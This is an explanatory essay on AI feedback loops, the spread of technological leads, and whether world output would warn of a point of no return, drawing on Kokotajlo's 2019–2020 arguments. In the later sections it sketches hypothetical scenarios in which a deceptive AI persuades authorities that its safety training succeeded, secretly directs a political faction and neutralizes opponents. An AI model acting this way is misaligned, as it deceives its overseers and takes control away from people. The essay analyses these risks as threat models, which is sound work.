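Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could now accelerate its own progress without growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs. They multiply three quantities: the return to research effort, the amount by which more capable AI raises research effort, and the amount by which more efficient software raises capability. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

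They set the first quantity at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. A 2.7-fold increase in computing power raises the index by about 6.5 points, and they assume an equal gain in software efficiency has the same effect. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point on the index raises research effort by about 15 percent.

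Almost no one has measured that effect directly. The researchers estimate it roughly from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so the estimate comes to 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly 12-fold rise in productivity over the same 16 points. The researchers also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but seems to be getting stronger.

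At 9 percent a point, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56. A loop this strong still speeds up progress, because each improvement leads to another 0.56 times as large, and the whole series adds up to about 2.3 times the original improvement. Progress would slow again if outside inputs grew more slowly.

The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain figures. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, rather than threefold. If that is right and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the loop already sustains itself. But if AI has only doubled productivity, which is the high end of the range in a broader survey of technical workers, the effect is about 4 percent per point. Research inputs may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold.

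Tadepalli distinguishes two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The next table uses Tadepalli's formula, with σ at 0.5, to show research output as a multiple of what the human researchers would produce alone.

| AI labor relative to human labor | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks | AI can do 99% of tasks |
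|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 100-fold | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, a larger AI workforce soon stops helping, because people cannot keep up with the other half. If AI can do nearly every task but supplies only ten times as much labor as people do, the ability to do more tasks adds nothing. An explosion therefore requires both the amount of AI labor and the share of tasks AI can do to grow fast enough, and Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each.

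The return for efficiency is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. It is based on a 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency and a 2.4-fold yearly increase in research staff. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, using data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, on the length of tasks that AI completes with a 50 percent success rate. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and software accounts for 46 percent of that growth. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli infers that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before.

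The uncertainty is very large. Tadepalli varied the inputs at random within plausible ranges, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases. That share depends on the ranges chosen, so it is not the probability of an explosion. A more informative result is that efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of cases. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of cases where efficiency grew slowest and in 85 percent of the fifth where it grew fastest.

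The capability estimate is especially doubtful. Taken literally, METR's trend implies that after one year AI could do all but 8 percent of the research tasks that now require people. This assumes that the tasks in METR's tests are representative of AI research, including its longest projects. Tadepalli's 49 percent figure also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, which is the loop's main physical constraint. Including it would make an explosion less likely.

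### Loops through chips and the wider economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) allows other sectors to respond. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Feedback loops that are too weak on their own can then sustain acceleration together. For example, suppose software and chip design each have a loop of strength 0.7, and each adds 0.4 through its effect on the other. Their combined strength is 1.1, above the threshold of 1 needed for acceleration.

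In a simple simulation based on recent trends, Davidson and colleagues automate software research completely and research in other sectors by only 5 percent, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Whether it will spread that quickly is the point in dispute. The simulation shows that the slow sectors may need little automation, but it does not show that they will get it in time.

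Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The loops that seem most likely to do so are therefore the slower ones, which run through factories and equipment.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examines the generation time, which is how long each round of AI improvement takes. Most models treat improvement as continuous, but a new AI system cannot help with research until someone has built it. Ord proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit in that time. If every round takes at least some minimum time, capability can grow faster than exponentially but always stays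 finite.

The doubling time of capability can hide this difference. Suppose each round takes three months and adds the square of the current capability level. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 within a year. The average doubling time falls from three months in the first round to 17 days in the fourth, but the next system still takes three months to build.

Ord expects generation times to stop shrinking at some minimum. A better way of training models may take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology may take decades. Progress might therefore speed up as AI takes over research, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once generation times reach their minimum, and then level off. Ord's result makes infinite growth less likely, but AI could still far outpace the rest of the economy, as it would with an 1,806-fold gain in one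 year.

### Whether capability and diffusion can decouple

AI could keep improving quickly while its use in the wider economy grows slowly. Weak links are one possible reason. Another, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that AI may become much better at AI research without improving as much at other work. AI can learn tasks such as making a program run faster by trial and error, because computers can easily check the result, but it is harder for them to check whether a business plan is sound. In the researchers' model, whether progress in AI software accelerates does not depend on how useful AI is elsewhere.

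Ord similarly argues that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kinds of AI good at work whose quality is hard to check. An infinite score on METR's measure of task length would mean only that AI had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer tasks in the test.

Many AI researchers also expect a long delay between capability and full use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 survey whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. The 69-year difference is weak evidence, because the wording of such questions can shift answers by 10 to 15 years and because the previous survey's median date for full automation was 48 years later.

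The opposing view is that AI cannot improve for long unless its use spreads, because wider use funds further progress. In Davidson and colleagues' model, higher output finances more research. Using AI can also generate training data. Cunningham and colleagues note that if progress still requires more computing power, even minor obstacles to using AI will reduce revenue and slow further growth.

For now this tie seems loose, because investors finance most of AI companies' spending in expectation of future profits. The companies therefore depend first on raising money, not on growth in total output. The tie tightens as spending grows. The extra US spending on the AI buildout is about 0.4 percent of world output. If it doubled every year, it would reach 26 percent of today's world output in six years. Investors would be unlikely to pay for that unless AI had begun to raise output substantially.

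Progress within AI research could also end the decoupling. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system good only at narrow technical work might discover how AI could learn from far fewer examples. Abilities previously confined to software could then spread quickly to other work.

A decoupled AI could do harm even if it spread slowly through the economy. Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner, because damage to one link can disable the whole chain. Someone could use an AI with superhuman software skills to attack the financial system long before AI had made the economy much more productive.

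### How long the gap can last

If AI research needs more computing power and AI labor substitutes poorly for it, software progress slows toward the pace at which the slow sectors supply chips and electricity. This limits the gap between AI and the rest of the economy. That supply has grown fast, though, so AI could still pull ahead for several years while investors keep paying for more hardware. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues fits this case best, because it implies a feedback loop that amplifies the effect of new hardware and other inputs but cannot yet replace them.

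The gap between the fast and slow sectors would be brief if AI improved broadly enough to do the slow sectors' work too, including designing factories and running companies. Its length would depend on construction times and on how soon governments gave permission. The gap might still become very wide, because a strong software loop could produce several generations of AI before the first new factory opened. Total output would then rise steeply, but perhaps only after the fastest progress in software was over.

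The gap can last only if software progress sustains itself on roughly fixed computing power, which requires returns to research effort high enough to make up for the scarcity of experiments. The progress must also stay mostly confined to work that computers can check and be of little use in the slow sectors. Tadepalli's estimates don't settle whether the first condition holds, even before accounting for the scarcity of experiments. The second becomes less likely to hold as AI improves, because software that is far better at mathematics and engineering should eventually help with chips, robots and power plants too.

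## How uneven acceleration changes the size of a technological lead

If AI research speeds up while everything around it lags, the leader in that research may pull away from its rivals. The size of its lead depends on how soon the rivals learn what it knows. Kokotajlo's argument about decisive strategic advantage, which prompted the doubt about the economic doubling time, depends on how fast this knowledge spreads, and the mistake he later found in the argument concerns the same issue.

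### The argument of 2019

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even in a gradual takeoff, there is at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project will be able to take over the world. He accepted Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He was responding to the common view that in a gradual takeoff many projects make progress together, trade and theft spread their discoveries, and coalitions hold back any project that gets slightly ahead. He called his case an argument by analogy and was not very confident in it.

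To compare armed forces across time, Kokotajlo used chess's Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 percent of the time. He guessed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country was at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. A 30-year lead would therefore have been enough for a decisive strategic advantage, although no great power ever had such a lead over the others.

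Kokotajlo admitted that the 30 years are an amateur's estimate. One reader objected that the Germany of 1939 would soon have run out of fuel in 1910, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied its army. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have conquered western Europe first. If the reader is right, a technological lead gives less of an advantage when the surrounding economy is too far behind to support it.

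His next premise is that the lead needed shrinks in proportion as technology speeds up. If technology advances 10 to 100 times as fast, 30 years of progress takes 3 to 0.3 years, so a lead of that length should be enough. Leads of a few months to a few years are already fairly common in technology.

The leader must also keep its lead for several years. Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to increase only a little, because the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of companies and governments. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed another four years to build its first bomb. He also thought a leading company could survive without selling its discoveries. DeepMind was then losing something like a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it.

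Such a company would not have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined, because it could use every public discovery as well as its own secret ones, while each rival could use only the public ones and its own. During the Industrial Revolution, England used laws to try to keep its new machinery from spreading abroad, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the knowledge out. Kokotajlo thought one company could keep secrets for a few years much more easily than a whole economy could for decades.

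In his sketch of how this might happen, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. The first is a year ahead of the second, but leaks, spying and sales narrow the lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, which looks like an arithmetic error, because at 10 to 100 times the speed they equal 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead reaches his 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

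### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* corrected his earlier argument, which had confused two ways of measuring a lead. An ideas lead is the number of discoveries the leader has that the follower lacks. A clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level.

In Kokotajlo's model, projects discover ideas and decide whether to hoard each one or make it public. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds new ones. Suppose first that every project hoards all its ideas. The leader has 200 ideas, the follower has 100, and both double their stock every year, so the follower is one year behind. A year later they have 400 and 200. The leader's advantage has doubled from 100 ideas to 200, but the follower is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway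 three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

Real projects get most of their ideas from others. If the leader makes 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90 percent from public research, most of its acceleration comes from research that speeds up its competitor equally. The technological gap between them grows only slightly, while the time the competitor needs to reach the leader's current level shrinks dramatically.

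For example, suppose each project gains about 100 ideas a year and the leader is 300 ideas ahead, which is a three-year lead. If research everywhere then becomes ten times as fast, the follower gains about 1,000 ideas a year and covers the same 300 in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need to be 3,000 ideas ahead. Kokotajlo thought this would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

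The premise about proportion still holds after the correction. A tenfold speed-up cuts the lead needed for a decisive strategic advantage from 30 years to three, but it also cuts the leader's actual lead from three years to less than four months, so the leader still has a tenth of the lead it needs. Kokotajlo concluded that a "strong automatic force" makes a decisive strategic advantage unlikely to the extent that many projects share in the takeoff.

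### When secrets escape at the old pace

Acceleration helps the technological leader and the follower equally only if knowledge spreads faster whenever research speeds up. The reader who doubted the economic doubling time questioned this assumption, since technology may speed up abruptly while the rest of the economy lags.

A simple formula shows what is at stake. Suppose the leader makes p discoveries a year and each reaches its rivals after a delay of d years. At any moment the rivals lack the discoveries of the last d years, so the ideas lead is

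p × d

If a 30-year lead would have been decisive at the old pace of 100 discoveries a year, the leader needs to be 3,000 discoveries ahead.

| Case | Discoveries a year (p) | Delay (d) | Ideas lead | Share of the 3,000 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 100 | 1 year | 100 | 3% |
| Discovery and spread both ten times as fast | 1,000 | 0.1 years | 100 | 3% |
| Only discovery ten times as fast | 1,000 | 1 year | 1,000 | 33% |

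A uniform speed-up leaves the ideas lead unchanged, because the faster pace and the shorter delay cancel out. If only discovery speeds up tenfold and the delay stays the same, the lead grows tenfold. That increase is still not enough in this example, but a thirtyfold speed-up with the same delay would be. World output could grow equally fast whether the speed-up is uniform or limited to discovery, so the economic doubling time could not distinguish the two cases.

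Some parts of the delay may shrink while others do not. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a rival who knew immediately how to copy a new model would still have to train its own, which might take three months. If the delay falls from a year to three months while discovery becomes ten times as fast, rivals learn each idea sooner, but the lead still grows from 100 ideas to 250.

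### Whether AI speeds up spying and copying

In 2019 Kokotajlo was unsure whether new technology would make leaks easier or harder. AI has since become much better at breaking into computers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, says two models tested in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in this ability that the institute has observed. The less advanced models that anyone can download are useful to attackers too. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, one of them, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

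This is evidence that theft will speed up, but it does not show by how much. Defenders can use the same systems to find and repair weaknesses, and the simulated networks in AISI's tests have no active defenders. Spying also requires people to win trust inside an organization, and AI may do little to speed that up.

A successful theft could also transfer much more than one discovery. Someone who copied a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would get the results of all the research behind it at once. The lead in ideas would suddenly disappear, though the thief might still not know how to build the next model.

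Rivals can also copy a model without stealing anything, by training their own on its answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's essay estimates that this might let a company reach similar abilities with several times less computing power. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) are enough to distill the model DeepSeek-R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distillation.

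Distillation requires access to the leader's model, so a company could stop it by no longer selling that access, but it would lose the revenue. Companies can also make distillation harder while they keep selling. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that better defenses against distillation and tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced chips could widen the Chinese lag from between three and six months to about nine. The lag therefore depends partly on policy, and it can grow even while technology speeds up.

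### Whether rivals make the same discoveries

Rivals can also discover an idea themselves. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies released their own within months, sometimes using several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI suggests that a breakthrough encourages rivals just by proving that the result is possible.

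Rediscovery is research, so it should speed up when research does, even if leaks do not. This puts a limit on the uneven-leak argument. Suppose each secret has a constant chance of leaking and a constant chance that a rival rediscovers it, and together these keep the average idea secret for one year. Let q be the share of secrets that end through rediscovery before the speed-up. If all research then becomes k times as fast while leaks stay at their old pace, the ideas lead grows by a factor of

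k / (kq + 1 − q)

The table shows the lead for a leader that starts with 100 secret ideas.

| Share of secrets that ended through rediscovery (q) | Ideas lead after a tenfold speed-up | Highest possible ideas lead, however fast research becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | no limit |
| 10% | 526 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 182 | 200 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

If rivals used to find half of the leader's secrets themselves, the lead can at most double. The uneven-leak argument therefore holds only if rivals rarely rediscover the leader's secrets. No one has measured q, the share they rediscover, for AI research, but the quick imitation of o1 suggests that it is well above zero for discoveries the leader reveals by selling a product. It could be much lower for a method a company uses only internally, since rivals would not know there was anything to find.

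The table also assumes that rivals' research speeds up as much as the leader's. Epoch AI expects this may stop being true, because companies with more computing power can run more copies of the best AI systems to help with research. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, combined. If only the leader's research speeds up, rivals take as long as before to rediscover its advances, and the lead grows in full proportion to p.

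### How much of the research one firm does

After his correction, Kokotajlo still saw one way a company could gain a decisive strategic advantage. A takeoff can last several years and still be concentrated, and he thought a company that did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably get far enough ahead.

A company's lead depends on its share of the world's research. Suppose a company starts level with everyone else and keeps its discoveries secret for three years, with no leaks or rediscovery, while the rest of the world publishes everything. If it does 10 percent of the world's research, its secret discoveries amount to 0.3 years of world progress. That equals 30 years of progress at the old pace only if progress is 100 times as fast, the top of Christiano's range. If it does 30 percent, its secret discoveries amount to 0.9 years of world progress, and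 a 33-fold speed-up is enough.

Christiano doubted that any company could do this, but he did not rule it out for a state. In the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo quotes him as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead technologically and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and that this would take less time as progress accelerated.

His doubt about companies was economic. A company that keeps its technology to itself gives up income it could spend on computers and more research. In a boom driven by AI, investors who could afford the leading project one year might be relatively poor the next. A project would already need a large fraction of the world's spending to own more computing power than everyone else combined. Anthropic and OpenAI together have revenue equal to about 0.1 percent of world output. A government, by contrast, can tax a growing economy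 and spend the money on a secret project.

Kokotajlo answered that a company would need to survive without revenue for only a few years, and that investors often wait that long. He also said he was imagining a company that gained control of the United States government from within, not one at war with the country. Christiano's argument is stronger if AI research mostly needs hardware, because money then buys progress directly. If research depends mostly on insights that a few people can keep to themselves, a company loses less by hoarding.

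A company can also sell access to a system without revealing how it works, as OpenAI and Anthropic do now. This lets it earn money while keeping many of its secrets, so hoarding and selling are less mutually exclusive than the simplest arguments on either side imply. Distillation is the main weakness of this strategy.

Rivals might respond by pooling their discoveries and withholding them from the leader. In 2019 Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be harder to form than a trade embargo, because AI progress comes more from rare individuals who talk face to face than from millions of separate transactions. He added that a successful coalition would be a project with a decisive strategic advantage. That is true by his definition, but a coalition of most of the world's governments would pose a very different danger from one company.

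### What the lag of open-weight models shows about the delay

The best available evidence on d comes from several groups' measurements of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained weights for anyone to download, while developers of closed models keep them private and sell access.

Epoch AI's current estimate and its earlier one, from October 2025, both use its Capabilities Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with American models in five fields, including mathematics and software engineering, and included two tests whose questions are not public. *How far behind are open models* (2026) combines 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag of individual models in days.

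| Source | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | about 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
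| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo | 93 and 177 days |

Most of the estimates fall between three and ten months (0.25 to 0.8 years), near the lower end of the 0.3 to 3 years that Kokotajlo thought might be decisive. On his assumptions, a ten-month lead would equal 30 years of the Industrial Revolution if progress were 36 times as fast as it was then. For a three-month lead to equal 30 years, progress would have to be 120 times as fast.

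Estimates differ on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it was between six and ten months for most of 2025 and had since narrowed. *How far behind are open models* finds that it has grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, come closest to testing whether d falls as p rises. They divide recent history into three eras, each with its own set of benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. This took 8.5 months in the second era and 4.8 months in the third. They report that the time halved with each new era, which implies about 17 months in the first. The average time between new closed models at the frontier also fell, from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third.

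Dividing the wait by the time between releases gives a rough version of p × d, with releases in place of discoveries. It comes to about 2.4 releases in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third. By this count the lead has barely changed, as it would under a uniform speed-up. The comparison is crude, because companies may be releasing smaller improvements more often, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the benchmarks partly by taste. Still, it doesn't support the idea that rivals have so far failed to keep up with a faster pace.

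Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its Capabilities Index has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a four-month lag for open models would equal about 4.7 points, but the measured gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress. Much of the difference arises because the four-month figure counts an open model as having caught up unless it is clearly worse in a statistical sense. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the lag is six months, or 7 points.

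All these figures are backward-looking because they compare today's open models with past closed ones. A strategist would also want to know how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Answering that requires a forecast, as scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The two measures can differ greatly during an acceleration. Suppose a follower stands where the leader stood six months ago, and three months ago the leader's pace rose from 100 discoveries a year to 1,000. The backward-looking lag is still six months, but the ideas lead has grown from 50 discoveries to 275. At 100 discoveries a year, the follower would need almost three years to reach the leader's present level.

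Scores also depend on what the test covers. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivaled the best American ones on key benchmarks. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed far behind the leading American models at hacking when British and American government testers examined it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI cautions that its score for Kimi K3's hacking ability comes from one benchmark of 41 tasks. Developers can also train for well-known public tests, which probably explains part of the longer lag on private ones.

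The lag of open-weight models is also an imperfect stand-in for d. Open developers trail partly because they have fewer computers, so they would still lag even if they knew every secret. The leader's closest rivals are usually other closed developers, whose lag is often shorter. The tests also cover only models that developers have made available to testers, so a leader that stopped sharing its models, as in Kokotajlo's sketch, would drop out of the comparison when its lead began to matter.

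### Whether ideas or time confer power

A reader asked Kokotajlo whether gaining a decisive strategic advantage should depend on the lead in ideas instead of clock time. He answered that it might, and called his own model "a bit janky". The model assumed that power came from a lead in time, but also that the lead needed would shrink as progress sped up, which amounts to counting ideas indirectly. He thought it would be good confirmation if historical data showed that the lead needed, in years, had fallen in step with the rise in discoveries per year, but he had no such data.

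If turning new technology into power takes a fixed amount of time, uneven acceleration does not help the leader. A one-year lead gives the same advantage whether it contains 100 discoveries or 1,000. This could apply to weapons that take years to build. Suppose the leader designs a much better drone and needs two years to build the factories. If rivals get the design after a year, they can start building before the leader's first factory opens and will be only a year behind. More discoveries widen the gap in weapons only after industry has had time to use them.

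Software can turn an idea into a capability almost immediately. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's review thought this was why AI is such a concern, but added that a strategic threat must eventually show up in something other than software. The same participant distinguished a broad advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one, an overwhelming lead in one important capability. For a tall advantage, which discoveries the leader has made matters more than how many. A reliable way to disable an enemy's defenses could be decisive within a very short lead, while a hundred secret improvements to chatbots might confer no power.

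Governments already have to judge how much a lead is worth. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026), asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and no one seemed to have a clear answer. Amodei's rule measures the lead in time. If ideas confer power, a six-month pause gives up ten times as much when research is ten times as fast.

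## Whether strategic advantage follows total output

A technological lead counts against the economic doubling time as a measure only if someone can use the lead to gain control over others before it shows up in output. Christiano, who considered output a good indicator of AI's effects, thought this unlikely. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that output and control are so loosely connected that either could change years before the other.

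### The 2020 case against GDP

In Kokotajlo's view, forecasters should care most about the point of no return, the time after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He expects this to be a period, not a single day, and thinks it could come long before any visible takeover, for example when a developer finishes training a dangerous system. His argument has five steps:

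1. If world output speeds up in the next 20 years or so, AI will almost certainly be the cause. Space mining, fusion power and 3D printing are unlikely to have such an effect in that time.
2. A point of no return brought about by AI would also be an effect of advances in AI.
3. The two effects may require different abilities.
4. Each effect has its own lag after the necessary abilities exist.
5. Neither event therefore dates the other, unless someone can show that the abilities are closely related and the lags similar.

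The date of each event is the date the necessary abilities arrive plus the lag. In the example below, AI gains the abilities needed for faster growth three years before those needed to take control. The two cases differ only in the lag before growth.

| Case | Growth abilities arrive | Lag before growth | Growth speeds up | Control abilities arrive | Lag before control | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
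| Slow deployment | Year 0 | 6 years | Year 6 | Year 3 | 1 year | Year 4 |
| Fast deployment | Year 0 | 1 year | Year 1 | Year 3 | 1 year | Year 4 |

Growth speeds up three years before the strategic advantage appears if deployment is fast, but two years after it if deployment is slow, even though the useful technology came first.

The slow case resembles the scenario in which Kokotajlo imagined world growth jumping from 3 to 300 percent a year. He calls a takeoff slow to the extent that the period before the point of no return meets five conditions: smaller failures have given warning, AI systems are diverse, people are alarmed about the risk, many projects share in the progress, and the world is already changing in strange ways. The scenario meets all five. Companies earn large profits from weaker AI, and everyone can see research speeding up. But products take years to spread widely enough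 to affect world output, and a deceptive AI needs much less time to neutralize its opponents, so people lose control before growth jumps.

A second scenario has the opposite mismatch. A government and a leading technology company take over the country's main computing centers and build an AI that matches people overall but costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It soon neutralizes its opponents, so the takeoff is fast in his sense. But the AI is so expensive, and legal restrictions and shortages of computing power slow further progress so much, that world output still doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, even though the warning comes after the point of no return.

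Kokotajlo concedes that the point of no return could instead come when growth speeds up, or even years later. As he says, this supports his main claim that output is a noisy guide, but it gives no reason to expect control to be lost before growth speeds up. In a later review of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, another version of the essay, he goes further, saying the point of no return will probably come first. Christiano still expected output to accelerate first, partly because he thought AI products would have short development cycles.

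The first two steps also limit the conclusion. Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI, so anything that delayed AI by 20 years would probably delay both. If their lags behind AI differ by only a few years, a government could use output growth to help distinguish a decade in which AI is dangerous from one in which it isn't, but not to determine whether it still has two years to act, which is what it would need to know.

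### Ways to take control without raising output

Much of the case depends on whether taking control is easier or quicker than speeding up the whole economy. New abilities tend to appear first in expensive systems, and Kokotajlo points out that automating many jobs requires AI to be cheaper than people. But a single very capable AI that secretly directed a political faction could be worth running even at a million dollars a day, or $365 million a year, which is about 0.0004 percent of world output.

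Kokotajlo thinks such an AI might not need an army, only to persuade the authorities that its safety training had worked and that the people asking for more safeguards were too cautious. Many respected people would probably be saying this already. A company or government that dismissed the risks could produce the same result by using weaker AI to win the argument.

Other scenarios involve no takeover. AI persuasion tools could damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on how to govern AI. Rival powers could keep their best technology secret instead of selling it, which would hold down output while the danger grew. Someone could also cause a global catastrophe. Kokotajlo believed that dozens of actors could already do this in 2020, but that none could speed up world growth.

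He thinks the variety of scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will happen before growth accelerates. One objection is that AI could be economically useful in even more ways, so some acceleration should come first. He answers that faster growth might require automating perhaps 30 percent of human tasks, and that by then AI might well have mastered the tasks needed for at least one route to a point of no return.

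How plausible this is depends on how many skills each route to control requires. Suppose AI masters tasks in random order and there are eight independent routes, one for each scenario he names. When AI has mastered 30 percent of tasks, the chance that at least one route is open is 53 percent if each route needs two particular tasks, 20 percent if it needs three and 2 percent if it needs five. His answer is much stronger if control requires a few specialized skills than if it requires general competence.

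It also matters whether firms have automated those tasks or merely could. In the earlier model of weak links, with σ at 0.5 and unlimited machines, automating 30 percent of tasks doubles output. If firms automated every task as soon as AI could do it, growth would be obvious by the time AI could do 30 percent of them. Kokotajlo's argument is stronger if firms adapt slowly, so that people are still doing the tasks long after AI could do them.

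Kokotajlo considers two cases. If the skills for growth and for taking control arrive together, AI goes quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything well, and the takeoff is so fast that output rises too late to be a useful measure. If they arrive separately, the skills for growth may come before or after those for control. A fast takeoff doesn't necessarily follow in the first case, because the skills could arrive together but improve gradually. Growth and the ability to take control would then rise side by side, much as Christiano expected.

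### Europe's expansion before 1700

Kokotajlo cites European expansion as a precedent, noting that European empires had a technological advantage and did most of their conquering before world output accelerated. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships and forts dominated the oceans. In Roodman's series, world output in 1700 was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and Kokotajlo thinks world growth picked up strongly only around 1850.

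He suggests that something like a point of no return had already passed by 1700. In the year 1000, no one could have said whether Western or Eastern powers would dominate the world. By 1700 the answer was fairly clear, and other peoples could do little to change it. The 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would shrink to between 1.5 and 15 years if history ran 10 to 100 times as fast, as in Christiano's slogan.

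A commenter replied that growth was already extraordinary by 1700. Britain's population had been growing by 0.14 percent a year, which means a doubling every 500 years. If the world had kept up that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, its population would have grown about 4,000-fold. The usual estimates are closer to 50-fold, or a doubling about every 1,060 years. The commenter also considered data for individual countries more reliable than world totals.

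Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than gross world product, because growth will presumably speed up there first, but he thought most of his argument still held. His figures for the world showed similar or faster growth at several earlier dates, including around 900 and after 1350, so an observer before 1700 could have attributed the latest rise to noise or to recovery from past disasters. The commenter answered that growth was unusually fast even over the whole period from 1000 to 1500, which includes both the disasters and the recovery.

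To see how much they disagreed, the commenter translated the episode into modern terms. The commenter would not be surprised if US output doubled in 15 years and then again in seven, and it became obvious only at the end of the second doubling that a faster kind of growth had begun. Kokotajlo added that respectable economists might still be calling it catch-up growth five years into the seven-year doubling. Growth would average about 10 percent a year during that doubling, so the figures would be unusual well before experts agreed on what they meant. Kokotajlo ended by saying that the Industrial Revolution was weaker evidence than he had thought for a gap between growth and the point of no return.

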